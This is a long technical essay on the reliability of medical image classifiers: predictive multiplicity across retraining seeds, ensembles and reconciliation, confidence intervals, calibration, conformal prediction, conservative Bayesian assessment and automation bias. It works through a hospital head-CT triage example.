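The most direct evidence about patients comes from *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), for which Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 1,500 models on abdominal CTs, blood-cell images, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For the main experiment, they paired each of these five datasets with each of four network architectures and trained 50 models per pair, or 1,000 in total. They used the other 500 to compare network sizes. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and within each group of 50 only the random starting weights of the last layer differed.

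All but two of the 1,000 models in the main experiment were indistinguishable from the best in their group by a test based on confidence intervals, but this does not prove that they were equally good. Only 156 breast ultrasounds were available for testing, and the best ResNet-50 model misclassified 9.6% of them. The confidence-interval test would have distinguished it only from models with an error rate of at least 21.8%. The researchers also ran McNemar's test, which is more sensitive. For one architecture on the abdominal CTs, only 12% of the other models were indistinguishable from the best by this test. Some of the gap between the best model and the others is luck, because the best of 50 results usually overstates a model's accuracy, but some models were probably worse.

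The share of cases on which at least one of the 50 models disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2%, for blood cells with the ConvNeXt architecture, to 50%, for breast ultrasounds with EfficientNet-B2. One dissenting model is enough for a case to count, so the second figure doesn't mean that half the patients received a random diagnosis. Two randomly chosen models disagreed on 10.6% of the ultrasounds. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) similarly argues that the harm from having many good models for predicting reoffending depends on how far their predictions overlap. The models can conflict much less than a worst-case analysis suggests.

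The table compares error with disagreement for EfficientNet-B2. The X-ray error is an estimate from a smaller and a larger version of the network:

| Images | Average error | Disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Abdominal CTs | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| Breast ultrasounds | 11.5% | 10.6% |
| Retinal scans | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| Chest X-rays | About 17% | 2.7% |

Disagreement estimates error well for the ultrasounds but very poorly for the X-rays, where a developer who relied on it would put the error at about a sixth of its real value.

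Lockfisch and colleagues also compared a version of EfficientNet with 5.3 million weights with one that had 19.5 million. In theory, larger networks can learn more intricate boundaries between classes, which might make different runs disagree more often. On retinal scans and breast ultrasounds, the larger network was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, and the share of cases on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. On the other three datasets, accuracy and unanimity both changed by less than one point. Larger networks therefore seem to reduce multiplicity when they also improve accuracy.

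More individual cases changed than the totals suggest. For breast ultrasounds, 30.8% of cases became or stopped being unanimous. Since the net gain was 12.8 points, about 22% must have become unanimous and 9% stopped being so. For X-rays, the total hardly changed, but 5.2% of cases changed status. A hospital that replaces its classifier with a larger one should therefore repeat the retraining test, because the old list of unstable cases may no longer apply.

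### Errors that every run shares

Retraining can show that a decision is unstable, but models that all agree can still be wrong, as happens with the X-ray models. Each model gives one of two answers for each finding, so when two models disagree, exactly one is wrong. Each is wrong on 17% of decisions and they disagree on 2.7%, so both are wrong on about 15.6%. Each model therefore makes more than nine-tenths of the other's errors.

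The training labels may be one cause. The researchers recorded uncertain labels as positive for three of the five findings they tested and as negative for the other two, and every model learned from these choices. Similarly, 30 models could all learn the trauma centres' "not urgent" labels for frail patients with large bleeds, and the conflict ratio would then be zero for some of the worst errors.

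*Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* treats low multiplicity as evidence that one class of models gives a definite answer, not that the answer is biologically true. Its attempt to certify individual cells using a set of models failed. The experts who audit the labels should therefore also reread scans on which all models agree, whether flagged or not.

### Combining the models

If the models disagree, the developer can combine several of them into an ensemble, for example by averaging their scores. Suppose the scores for the hospital's scan follow a bell curve across runs, with a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.04. A single run then flags the scan about 60% of the time. The average of 30 runs has a standard deviation of only 0.04/√30, or about 0.007, so it exceeds the threshold about 91% of the time. Bagging similarly trains models on bootstrap samples and averages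 their predictions. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) proves more generally that, with enough models, bagging can make any learning method with bounded outputs as stable across seeds as the developer requires.

Lockfisch and colleagues object that bagging takes a lot of computation for large networks, and they cite a recommendation to train at least 200 models. Leaving out examples can also make the models worse when a disease is rare. They prefer ensembles in which every model learns from all the data and only the random choices differ. Bootstrap samples are still useful for finding decisions that depend on a few scans, but an ensemble for daily use should learn from every urgent scan available.

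An ensemble can also withhold a decision when its members disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues tested ensembles of two, five and ten models that answered only if all members agreed. Larger ensembles answered fewer cases but were generally more accurate on those they answered. With ResNet-50 on abdominal CTs, agreement rose from 95.9% between two single models to 97.5% between two ensembles of ten. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) proposes a similar rule with an adjustable level of agreement and notes that the withheld cases generally have a higher error rate than the rest.

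Breast ultrasounds were an apparent exception. With ResNet-50, agreement fell from 90.0% between single models to 87.9% between ensembles of ten. Nearly all the shortfall from full agreement must have come from abstentions by the second ensemble, which the measure does not count as agreement. Two ensembles of ten are almost never unanimous for opposite answers. Even if runs split evenly on a case with two classes, the chance is only about one in 500,000. On chest X-rays, the ensembles could not catch the errors that all their members shared.

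### Reconciling two models

Reconciliation methods change the models' scores until they agree. Aaron Roth and colleagues proposed one in 2023, and *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) tested it. When two models give a large group very different average scores, at least one average must be wrong, and the method uses the group's actual outcomes to correct it. Suppose model A's scores for 200 validation scans average 0.30 and model B's average 0.08. If 36 of the scans, or 18%, are urgent, A's average is too high by 0.12 and B's is too low by 0.10. The algorithm subtracts 0.12 from each of A's scores for the group, which lowers A's average squared loss there by 0.12², or 0.0144. It can later raise B's scores in the same way.

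The algorithm repeats this until the share of cases on which the models differ by more than a chosen amount falls below a chosen limit. Each correction reduces a model's squared loss, so the process must end. On five datasets commonly used in fairness research, Behzad and colleagues found that it ended quickly and left the models almost identical. They also show that if one model is accurate for a sufficiently large minority group, reconciliation makes the others accurate for that group too, whereas simple averaging may lose some of that accuracy. This is not guaranteed for a very small group, because it contains too few labelled cases to show which model is wrong.

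Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) developed a version for larger sets of models in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*. It corrects the most conflicting pairs of models first. They applied it to 25 models on each of four datasets about people's income, reoffending, house moves and travel. Differences of more than 0.05 between models' scores became 91% to 99.8% less frequent. Accuracy was between 0.7% lower and 2.6% higher than with averaging the scores.

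Agreement between models again did not remove the errors they shared. Haghighat and colleagues therefore add a second step, which compares each model's score with the outcomes of similar validation cases and shifts the score if it is consistently too high or too low. By their measure, this step brought scores closer to those outcomes. The measure is doubtful because it averages the absolute gaps between score and outcome, which favours extreme scores. If 30% of similar cases are positive, a score of 0.3 has an average gap of 0.42, while a score of 0 has an average gap of 0.30. On its own, the step also slightly reduced accuracy on all four datasets.

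A third step changes labels that the models' combined predictions strongly contradict. This may fix clerical errors, but if all the models make the same mistake, it replaces a correct label with a wrong one. In the hospital, it could change the correct labels on the rare bleeds in frail patients, so an expert should read those scans before anyone changes a label.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

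Some researchers see multiplicity as an opportunity, because when many models are equally accurate, a developer can choose one that is fairer, simpler or more robust. Behzad and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that organisations should have a duty to search for the least discriminatory of these models. The hospital could ask for the model that misses the fewest small bleeds on maker B's scanners. As with lucky seeds, the developer should confirm the choice on new scans.

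Diversity among classifiers can also protect people from being rejected everywhere for the same reason. Suppose two employers use classifiers that each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If the classifiers are identical, both reject the same 10%, but if their errors are independent, both reject only 1%. This argument is weaker for an emergency patient, who usually has one scan in one hospital and gets no second chance elsewhere. Lockfisch and colleagues accept that an isolated arbitrary decision need not be wrong in itself, but argue that patients are entitled to consistent treatment based on evidence.

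### A proposal under the EU AI Act

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose using conflict ratios to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which regulates medical devices and other high-risk systems. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 11, together with an annex, requires technical documentation to include the "degrees of accuracy for specific persons", and Article 13 requires that users be given similar information where appropriate. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that high overall accuracy is not enough if equally good models disagree about a particular person.

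Their legal argument is open to question because the Act's full wording in both places is "specific persons or groups of persons". A provider could plausibly comply by reporting results for groups, such as patients over 80. They also acknowledge that technical standards, which were unfinished when they wrote, will determine how providers measure performance in practice. Their proposal is best read as one possible way to comply.

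They suggest that the provider, here the developer, keep a small set of alternative models and give the deployer, here the hospital, a tool that reports the conflict ratio for every new case. The provider would also report the share of test cases whose ratio exceeds a chosen level. A modest number of models may be enough. On a binary version of a well-known reoffending dataset, there was conflict among 500 retrained decision trees on 48% of cases, compared with 52% for a complete set of more than two million trees. Nobody can list the complete set for a large neural network, so it is uncertain whether 500 models would do as well for neural networks.

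The result also depends on which models count as equally good. Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best, so some of the conflict probably came from worse models. The hospital should ask for a much narrower margin, based on its own weighted errors. Frohnapfel and colleagues also warn that a ratio of zero may mean only that there were too few models or that they were too similar.

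When the ratio is high, they recommend that deployers involve a person in the decision. At the hospital a radiologist reads every scan, so the seed can change how soon a patient's scan is read but may not change the diagnosis. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that studies of multiplicity generally do not test whether different model outputs lead people to different decisions. Its design for university admissions randomly assigns a reviewer to see scores from one of two equally accurate models. The hospital could run a similar test to see whether radiologists' readings change with the seed, using archived scans so that a delay would harm nobody.

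## Working out how much reliability the tests support

Retraining shows which decisions depend on chance, but to learn how often the classifier is wrong, the hospital has to test it on scans with reliable labels. Suppose the hospital tests the classifier on 400 of its own scans and it gets 380 right. Its accuracy on those scans is exactly 95%, and the hospital has to estimate from that how accurate it will be on future scans.

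### What a score on 400 cases supports

The textbook 95% confidence interval for a share p observed in n cases is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 380 correct out of 400, this gives an interval of about 93% to 97%. The 95% confidence means that if the hospital drew many test sets of 400 scans, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true accuracy. Grote and colleagues stress that such a guarantee holds only before the sample is drawn. An unlucky sample can mislead without showing any sign of the problem. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many scans, so the hospital would need about 1,800 for a margin of one percentage point.

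The formula works badly for small samples and for shares close to 0 or 1. If the classifier finds 18 of 20 urgent scans, the formula puts its sensitivity between 77% and 103%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The midpoint of the Wilson interval is the share the hospital would get after adding about two successes and two failures to the data. The interval is 70% to 97% for 18 of 20, and 92.4% to 96.7% for 380 of 400. In simulations, Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found the textbook interval among the least accurate methods and the Wilson interval much better. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also ranks the Wilson interval among the best for right-or-wrong data. The Clopper-Pearson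 interval, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes, contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, but it is usually wider. For 18 of 20, it is 68% to 99%.

Many published results come without a confidence interval. In an informal search of psychology articles that used language models as classifiers, Anglin found that fewer than half reported any measure of uncertainty. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026) examines a reported accuracy of 95.0% for an autism classifier tested on 60 people. If that means 57 correct answers, the Wilson interval is 86.3% to 98.3%. This range doesn't account for variation between training runs or any advantage from picking the best of several models.

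### When the test finds no errors

If a classifier makes no errors on 300 test cases, its error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for unanimous retraining runs. The upper limit for n error-free cases is about 3/n, so showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. If the classifier makes one error, the test needs about 470 cases to support the 1% limit and about 4,740 to support the 0.1% limit.

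The test cases must be the kind that the claim covers. To show that the classifier misses fewer than 1% of urgent scans, the hospital needs to test it on 300 urgent scans and find no misses. Because 2% of arriving scans are urgent, the hospital would have to label about 15,000 scans to find that many.

All these calculations assume that future cases resemble the test cases. A test on the trauma centres' scans therefore sets no limit on the error rate in a general emergency department, however many scans it includes.

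The calculations also assume that the test cases are independent. Suppose the 400 scans come from 40 patients, ten from each. If errors on images of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of 73 independent images. The interval widens to about 87% to 98%. Anglin's simulations show that a correct interval also needs an adjustment for the small number of people. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give an example in which a majority vote classifies seven of ten participants correctly. The interval for that 70% runs from 35% to 93%.

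### How errors build up over repeated decisions

An error rate that is acceptable for one decision may be unacceptable for a series of them. In the inspection example from Stadelmann and colleagues, 95% accuracy per image meant a 78.5% chance of at least one error in an object's 30 images, assuming independent errors. To reduce that chance to 5%, the system would have to be right on 99.83% of images, and confirming this would take about 1,750 error-free test images.

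If the errors are fully shared, so that the classifier gets all 30 images of an object right or all 30 wrong, the chance of at least one error is only 5%. The average number of errors per object is 1.5 whether errors are shared or independent, but shared errors all fall on one object in twenty. Real systems usually lie in between. If 2% of objects are so badly lit that the classifier misreads every image, and the remaining errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 61%. Accuracy per image is the same in all these cases, so the developer has to test whole objects.

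For head CTs, the rule that combines the images determines which errors build up. Suppose the system flags a scan when any of its 30 images looks urgent, and each image of a healthy patient has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the system flags 26% of healthy scans. If it also has a 20% chance of missing a bleed on each of the four images where the bleed is visible, it misses the bleed on all four only 0.16% of the time. But if the bleed is equally faint on all four images, so that the system misses it on either all of them or none, it misses the bleed 20% of the time. Assuming independence therefore overstates the false alarms and understates the misses, which are the worse error.

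### Measuring and repairing calibration

Accuracy tests do not show whether a score of 0.14 means a 14% chance. To check that, the hospital can group test scans by score and compare the average score in each group with the share that are urgent (invented numbers):

| Score | Scans | Average score | Share urgent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 900 | 0.01 | 1% (9 scans) | 0 |
| 0.05 to 0.30 | 80 | 0.14 | 5% (4 scans) | 0.09 |
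| Above 0.30 | 20 | 0.60 | 40% (8 scans) | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of scans: 0.9 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.09 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.011. The ECE is very low even though scores around the hospital's threshold of 0.1 are nearly three times too high. It also depends on how the hospital groups the scans, and small groups give imprecise estimates. For example, four urgent scans out of 80 are compatible with a true share of 2% to 12%. The usual version of ECE uses only the score of the more likely class, so the hospital should ask for one based on the urgent score.

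The Brier score can be calculated without groups, but it combines calibration and the ability to tell cases apart in one number. The calibration slope is the multiplier of z that best fits the outcomes when a constant is also fitted. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme. Baygin and colleagues constructed three sets of scores that rank cases equally well, each with an AUC of 0.825, but have slopes of 2.08, 1.04 and 0.52.

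Temperature scaling and Platt scaling can correct the slope. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces scores with observed frequencies and merges neighbouring groups whenever a higher score would otherwise get a lower frequency. For example, if 6% of scans scored near 0.14 are urgent, but only 4% of an equal number scored near 0.20 are, both groups get 5%. Isotonic regression needs more labelled cases because it is more flexible. Whichever method the hospital uses, it must check the correction on scans that it did not use to fit it.

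### Calibration when the data change

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested whether such repairs still work when the data changes. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including classifying chest X-rays, mammograms, retinal photographs and tissue slides. They compared five training losses and ten ways to recalibrate the finished models. They tested each model on images from its original source and on images that differed in ways found in practice, such as a new scanner, another patient population or a different tissue stain.

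Without recalibration, the best loss was cross-entropy with label smoothing and entropy regularisation. Label smoothing moves the training targets slightly towards equality, here lowering the correct class's target from 1 to 0.975 when there are two classes. Entropy regularisation rewards the model for spreading its probability over the classes. On changed data, models trained from scratch with both had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks, and on two tasks their ECE was half that of models trained with plain cross-entropy. After recalibration, however, no loss was consistently better than plain cross-entropy.

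The most effective addition to recalibration was a small set of texture photographs, about one for every ten calibration images. Adding them improved calibration on changed data in all eight tasks, and simple temperature scaling with them did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data. On several tasks, however, calibration on familiar data got worse. This is probably because a texture belongs to none of the classes, so fitting the temperature to it makes every score less extreme. That improves calibration if a shift has made the model overconfident, but worsens it otherwise.

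A correction meant to reduce overconfidence could lead the hospital to flag many healthy patients, because it makes low scores less extreme. Dividing z by 2 turns a score of 0.02 into 0.125, which is above the threshold of 0.1. The hospital should check how the correction changes its flags, since ECE alone would not show this.

Starting from large pretrained networks and averaging three models each improved calibration on both familiar and changed data. For these ensembles, recalibrating each model before averaging worked best on changed data, while adding the texture pictures often made calibration worse. Roschewitz and colleagues compared methods by their average results, so a hospital still has to measure calibration on its own scans.

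### When to withhold a decision

A classifier can also abstain, passing a case to a person instead of deciding it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the burden of the person's review compares with the harm from likely errors. Suppose a duty doctor can review a scan within minutes and always decides correctly, and that a review counts as a loss of 0.5, a false alarm as 1 and a missed urgent scan as 9. For a scan with probability p of being urgent, the expected loss is 9p for clearing it, 1 − p for flagging it and 0.5 for asking the doctor. The best policy is to clear scans with p below 0.056, flag those above 0.5 and ask the doctor about the rest. For the scan scored at 0.14, the three expected losses are 1.26, 0.86 and 0.5, so the doctor should review it.

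At a score of 0.1, clearing and flagging both have an expected loss of 0.9. At any other score, one of them has a lower expected loss, so asking would never be worthwhile if its own expected loss were above 0.9.

A developer who reports the accuracy of a classifier that can abstain should also report how many cases it declines to answer, because a system can reach almost any accuracy by answering only the easiest ones. Abstention based on scores also does not catch confident errors. If the classifier scores a frail patient's large bleed at 0.01 because similar training scans were mislabelled, the scan never reaches the duty doctor.

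### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction gives each case a set of possible classes instead of a single answer, and chooses the sets so that a stated share of them, say 90%, contain the true class. The common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained classifier and some labelled cases that it was not trained on, called the calibration set. With nine calibration scans, it works like this:

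1. For each calibration scan, subtract the score of its true class from 1. A large result means that the classifier gave the truth a low score.
2. Sort the results. Suppose they are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80.
3. Multiply the number of scans plus one by 0.9 and round up. Here 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the ninth result, 0.80, becomes the limit.
4. For a new scan, include every class for which 1 minus the score is at most 0.80, which means every class with a score of at least 0.20.

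A scan with an urgent score of 0.9 gets the set {urgent}. A scan with an urgent score of 0.3 gets a set containing both classes, which the hospital can treat as an abstention.

If the new scan comes from the same source as the nine others, its result is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the results are put in order. The set leaves out the true class only if the new result is the largest. The chance of that is one in ten, so the set has a 90% chance of including the true class. This holds for any classifier, but a poor one produces larger, less useful sets.

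The scan that scored 0.14 gets the set {not urgent}, although under the hospital's costs, it should be flagged. This form of conformal prediction treats all errors as equally bad, so it cannot replace a threshold based on costs.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over similar cases, so this patient's set may have more or less than a 90% chance of being right, given what the scan shows. Coverage can also fall below 90% for a particular class or patient group, as *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns. At a hospital where 2% of scans are urgent, a program that always answered {not urgent} would cover 98% of cases and miss every bleed. The hospital can reduce this problem by setting a separate limit for the urgent class, using only urgent calibration scans. It needs at least nine such scans for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%.

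The average also covers all the calibration sets that the hospital might have drawn, but in practice the hospital draws one and keeps it. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured the effect of this on images of nine types of bowel tissue. With a target of 90% and only ten calibration images, 19% of calibrations gave a coverage below 85%. Theory predicts about 20%, because the limit is then the largest of ten results, and the chance that all ten fall within the lowest 85% of possible results is 0.85^10. With 200 calibration images, the shortfall disappeared. Kladny and colleagues conclude that the guarantee is mathematically valid but of little practical use for small calibration sets. For a separate limit on the urgent class, all 200 calibration scans would have to be urgent, and the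 hospital would have to label about 10,000 arriving scans to find that many.

The guarantee can fail badly when the population changes. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) took kidney-disease models developed on one public dataset and tested them on MIMIC, a large collection of American hospital records. Coverage there was 22% to 25%, against a target of 90%. Two of the models still gave nearly every patient a set with one class, so about three-quarters of patients got a single wrong answer. The paper sensibly recommends tracking coverage as a warning signal, but coverage can be measured only once the true diagnoses are known.

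Coverage does not always collapse under shift. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study from the COVID-19 pandemic, reports coverage between 83.6% and 99.9% on validation data and between 12% and 100% on later data. Two standard tests detected shift on every task, so they could not be used to identify the tasks where coverage had failed. A method that keeps adjusting the limit restored average coverage but made the sets substantially less informative.

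A change in class frequencies can break the guarantee, even if the images within each class look the same. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows this by resampling a test set, and recommends weighting the calibration cases to match the class frequencies expected in use. The hospital could do this for the fall in urgent cases from 20% to 2%, but not for changes it does not know about.

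### Conservative Bayesian assessment

For critical uses, an error-free test of practical length often provides too little evidence on its own, and assessors also want to count evidence about how carefully a system was built. Bayesian statistics allows this. The assessor states a prior, which gives the probability of each possible error rate before the test, and updates it with the results. But few assessors can justify a complete prior, and an optimistic guess can produce an optimistic conclusion. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

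Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the formula for a binary classifier. Suppose the assessor has confidence a that the error rate is at most e, and wants to claim that it is at most a larger number b. After n decisions without an error, the worst-case confidence in that claim is

a(1 − e)^n / [a(1 − e)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n]

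The least favourable prior puts all the probability on two error rates. The first is the target e, the rate at which a classifier that meets the target is least likely to have a clean run. The second is just above b, where a classifier whose error rate exceeds b is most likely to have one.

Let e be 1 in 10,000 and b be 1 in 1,000. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the target needs about 830 error-free decisions to reach 95% confidence in the claim. One who starts with 50% needs about 3,270, slightly more than the 3,000 required by the ordinary calculation. The saving therefore comes entirely from the prior confidence, which the assessor has to defend with evidence from earlier tests, comparable systems or the development process.

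A single error greatly reduces confidence. Suppose the assessor starts with 90% confidence, is certain that the error rate is no lower than 1 in 100,000, and learns that decision 831 was wrong. Confidence then drops from 95% to about 17% under the formula for a failure of unknown type, and restoring it takes about 4,600 further correct decisions. If the assessor learns that the error was a miss, confidence drops to zero and never recovers. This is because the stated beliefs allow for a good classifier whose errors are all false alarms, and a single miss rules that out.

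So an assessor with less detailed records can end up more confident, which Salako and Muhammad present as a danger of coarse data. The permanent zero comes from an extreme prior that hardly anyone would hold, and it disappears if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of error. But their advice to log whether each error was a miss or a false alarm is sound.

Salako's *Loss-size and Reliability Trade-offs Amongst Diverse Redundant Binary Classifiers* (2020) shows that among classifiers with the same expected loss, the one that errs least often has the largest average loss per error. With the hospital's loss values, a classifier that misses an urgent finding on 0.1% of scans and raises no false alarms has an expected loss of 0.009 per scan. So does one that raises false alarms on 0.9% of scans and misses nothing. The first is 99.9% accurate and the second 99.1%, but many doctors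 would prefer the second.

Salako also proposes measuring the chance of a long run of correct decisions. If an assessor gives the classifier an even chance of getting 300 decisions in a row right, and it then does so, the worst-case error rate is 1 − 0.5^(1/300), or 0.23%. The chance that the next 300 are also right is then at least 50%. In this worst case, the test adds nothing to the assessor's original estimate, because the least favourable prior treats the error rate as already known. Both methods also assume independent decisions under stable conditions, which Salako and Muhammad call approximate at best.

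### Whether a track record can justify trust

Philosophers disagree about whether good test results can justify relying on a system whose workings nobody understands. *Grounds for trust* (2019) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all the steps that would justify its result. A network with millions of weights is opaque in this sense, even to its developer.

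Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a track record alone does not justify relying on a neural network. Training can produce many models with equal test scores that behave differently in use, and in many fields unusual cases are too varied for any test set to include them all. Because the network is opaque, scientists cannot inspect it to see where it will fail. They also cannot trust it as they trust a thermometer, which relies on a known physical process, or an expert, whose reasons others can examine. Duede nevertheless accepts that relying on such models can be justified, but he thinks the justification must be of a new kind, perhaps based on experiments that probe how a network behaves. Grote and colleagues object that he says little about what this justification would look like.

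His argument is strongest for rare conditions, where test results provide the least evidence. A random sample of the hospital's own scans supports a claim about the average error rate on such scans, whether or not anyone understands the network. But a condition that appears on one scan in 10,000 has a 74% chance of being absent from a test of 3,000 scans, so the classifier could misread every case of it without the test revealing the problem. Grote and colleagues describe a view on which a process needs to be reliable only in circumstances sufficiently similar to the present case. On that view, the hospital would be justified in relying on the classifier for common kinds of scan but not for rare ones.

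In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defends an alternative called computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it tends to give true outputs. Nobody has to see inside the algorithm, because the evidence for its reliability comes from outside: its technical performance, its basis in sound scientific practice, and its acceptance by communities of experts after critical debate.

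Durán's example shows why performance is only part of this evidence. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals", and reported an AUC of 0.954. Durán reads this as about 95% correct answers, but AUC measures how well the network ranks one group above the other. When they retrained the network on random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not just overfitting. Durán argues that they were still not justified in judging anyone a criminal by their facial features. The example is persuasive, although it partly reflects a bad label. The "criminals" were people wanted by the police or convicted in court, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the network could predict who was wanted or convicted.

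Head CTs are a better case for Durán, because doctors know independently that bleeding is visible on them. But Grote and colleagues doubt that outside evidence can generally settle whether a system is reliable, because computational reliabilism relies on established standards for using such systems, and those standards are disputed in medicine and criminal justice. They also point out that an accuracy test does not show whether doctors make more reliable decisions with the software. Ideally a randomised trial would show that, though such trials are harder to design for software than for drugs.

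## Relying on a classifier in operation

A hospital that buys a classifier usually cannot retrain it or inspect its weights, and few hospitals can run a randomised trial. Most of a hospital's protection has to come from the contract and the way its staff use the flags, both of which it controls.

### What to ask the supplier

The hospital should ask these questions before it signs:

| Question | What the hospital does with the answer |
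|---|---|
| Which hospitals, scanners and patients supplied the training scans, and in which years? | Finds groups among its own patients with few training scans and tests those groups first |
| What counted as "urgent", who assigned the labels, and how often did second readers disagree? | Checks that its own doctors mean the same by "urgent" and estimates how far wrong labels have shifted the scores |
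| Which loss, class weights and recalibration produced the scores, and where is the threshold? | Works out what a score of 0.1 means and sets a threshold that fits its own costs |
| Which optimiser settings did the supplier use, and how many decisions changed when it retrained with other seeds? | Learns which decisions depend on chance and gets a yardstick for later updates |
| What are the error rates by age, sex, scanner and type of finding, and how many cases is each based on? | Sees whether a good average hides a weak group, or whether the test was too small to tell |

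A supplier may withhold some of this information as a trade secret. The hospital can often accept results instead of details of how the classifier was trained. For example, it can use the number of decisions that changed between training runs even if the settings stay secret, while it would learn almost nothing from the name of the optimiser.

The hospital can make up for some of what the supplier refuses to disclose. It can measure error rates by group and recalibrate the scores on its own scans, at some expense. But only the supplier knows what was in the training set and how much retraining changes the decisions. If it won't disclose these, the hospital should use the classifier for fewer purposes.

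The contract should give the hospital the score and the flag for every scan, the version number of the classifier that produced each result, notice of every update, and the right to go back to the previous version.

### Conditions of use

The hospital's classifier sets the order of the reading list without anyone's approval, but it only advises on the diagnosis, because a radiologist reads every scan. A false alarm therefore delays other patients by a few minutes. A patient whose scan the classifier misses waits about as long as they would have without the software, or slightly longer, because flagged scans move ahead of theirs. A maximum waiting time for unflagged scans limits that delay.

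This arrangement can change even if the software does not. A short-staffed department might start leaving unflagged scans until the morning, so that the lack of a flag means nobody reads the scan that night. The hospital's tests did not cover that use, so the written conditions should forbid it until new tests do.

The conditions should also state when the system should give no score and when staff should switch it off. It should give no score for a body part, scanner or age group that the tests did not cover. Staff should switch it off if many eligible scans stop receiving scores, as happened in Dublin without anyone noticing, or if a new version has not been tested. Someone on every shift needs the authority to switch it off, and the department then needs another way to decide which scans to read first, such as the referring doctor's estimate of urgency.

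A limit on errors is harder to set, because misses also cluster by chance. Suppose the hospital sees 20 urgent scans a month and expects the classifier to catch 90% of them. The chance of five or more misses in a month is then about 4%, but it would be about 76% if sensitivity had fallen to 70%, so five is a reasonable limit. Over a year, though, a classifier that is still working as expected has a 41% chance of reaching that limit at least once, so five misses should start an investigation rather than end the contract.

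### How staff respond to flags and scores

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested both wrong predictions and abstention on 259 American clinicians. Each clinician decided on treatments for nine patients with acute respiratory failure, drawn from 45 slightly altered real cases. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. The clinicians handled the first three cases alone. For the other six, a random half saw all the AI's predictions. For the other half, the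 system withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the decisions for which the prediction was one of those marked for withholding:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

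Withholding the predictions removed the extra overtreatment but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction about a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Because the unaided cases always came first, tiredness could explain part of the rise in missed treatments, which was nearly the same in both groups. Among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support software before, withholding raised missed treatments by 2 percentage points, compared with 13 among the rest. That comparison was exploratory, and the 78 were also older and more often physicians.

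The result affects the hospital's plan to pass uncertain scans to a duty doctor. The earlier calculation for the scan scored at 0.14 assumed that the doctor always decides correctly. It gave an expected loss of 0.5 for passing the scan on, against 0.86 for flagging it. If the doctor misses a share m of urgent scans, the loss from passing it on becomes 0.5 + 9 × 0.14 × m, and flagging is better once m exceeds 29%. The hospital should therefore measure how accurately its doctors judge the scans passed to them, and its screens should clearly distinguish "no score" from "not flagged".

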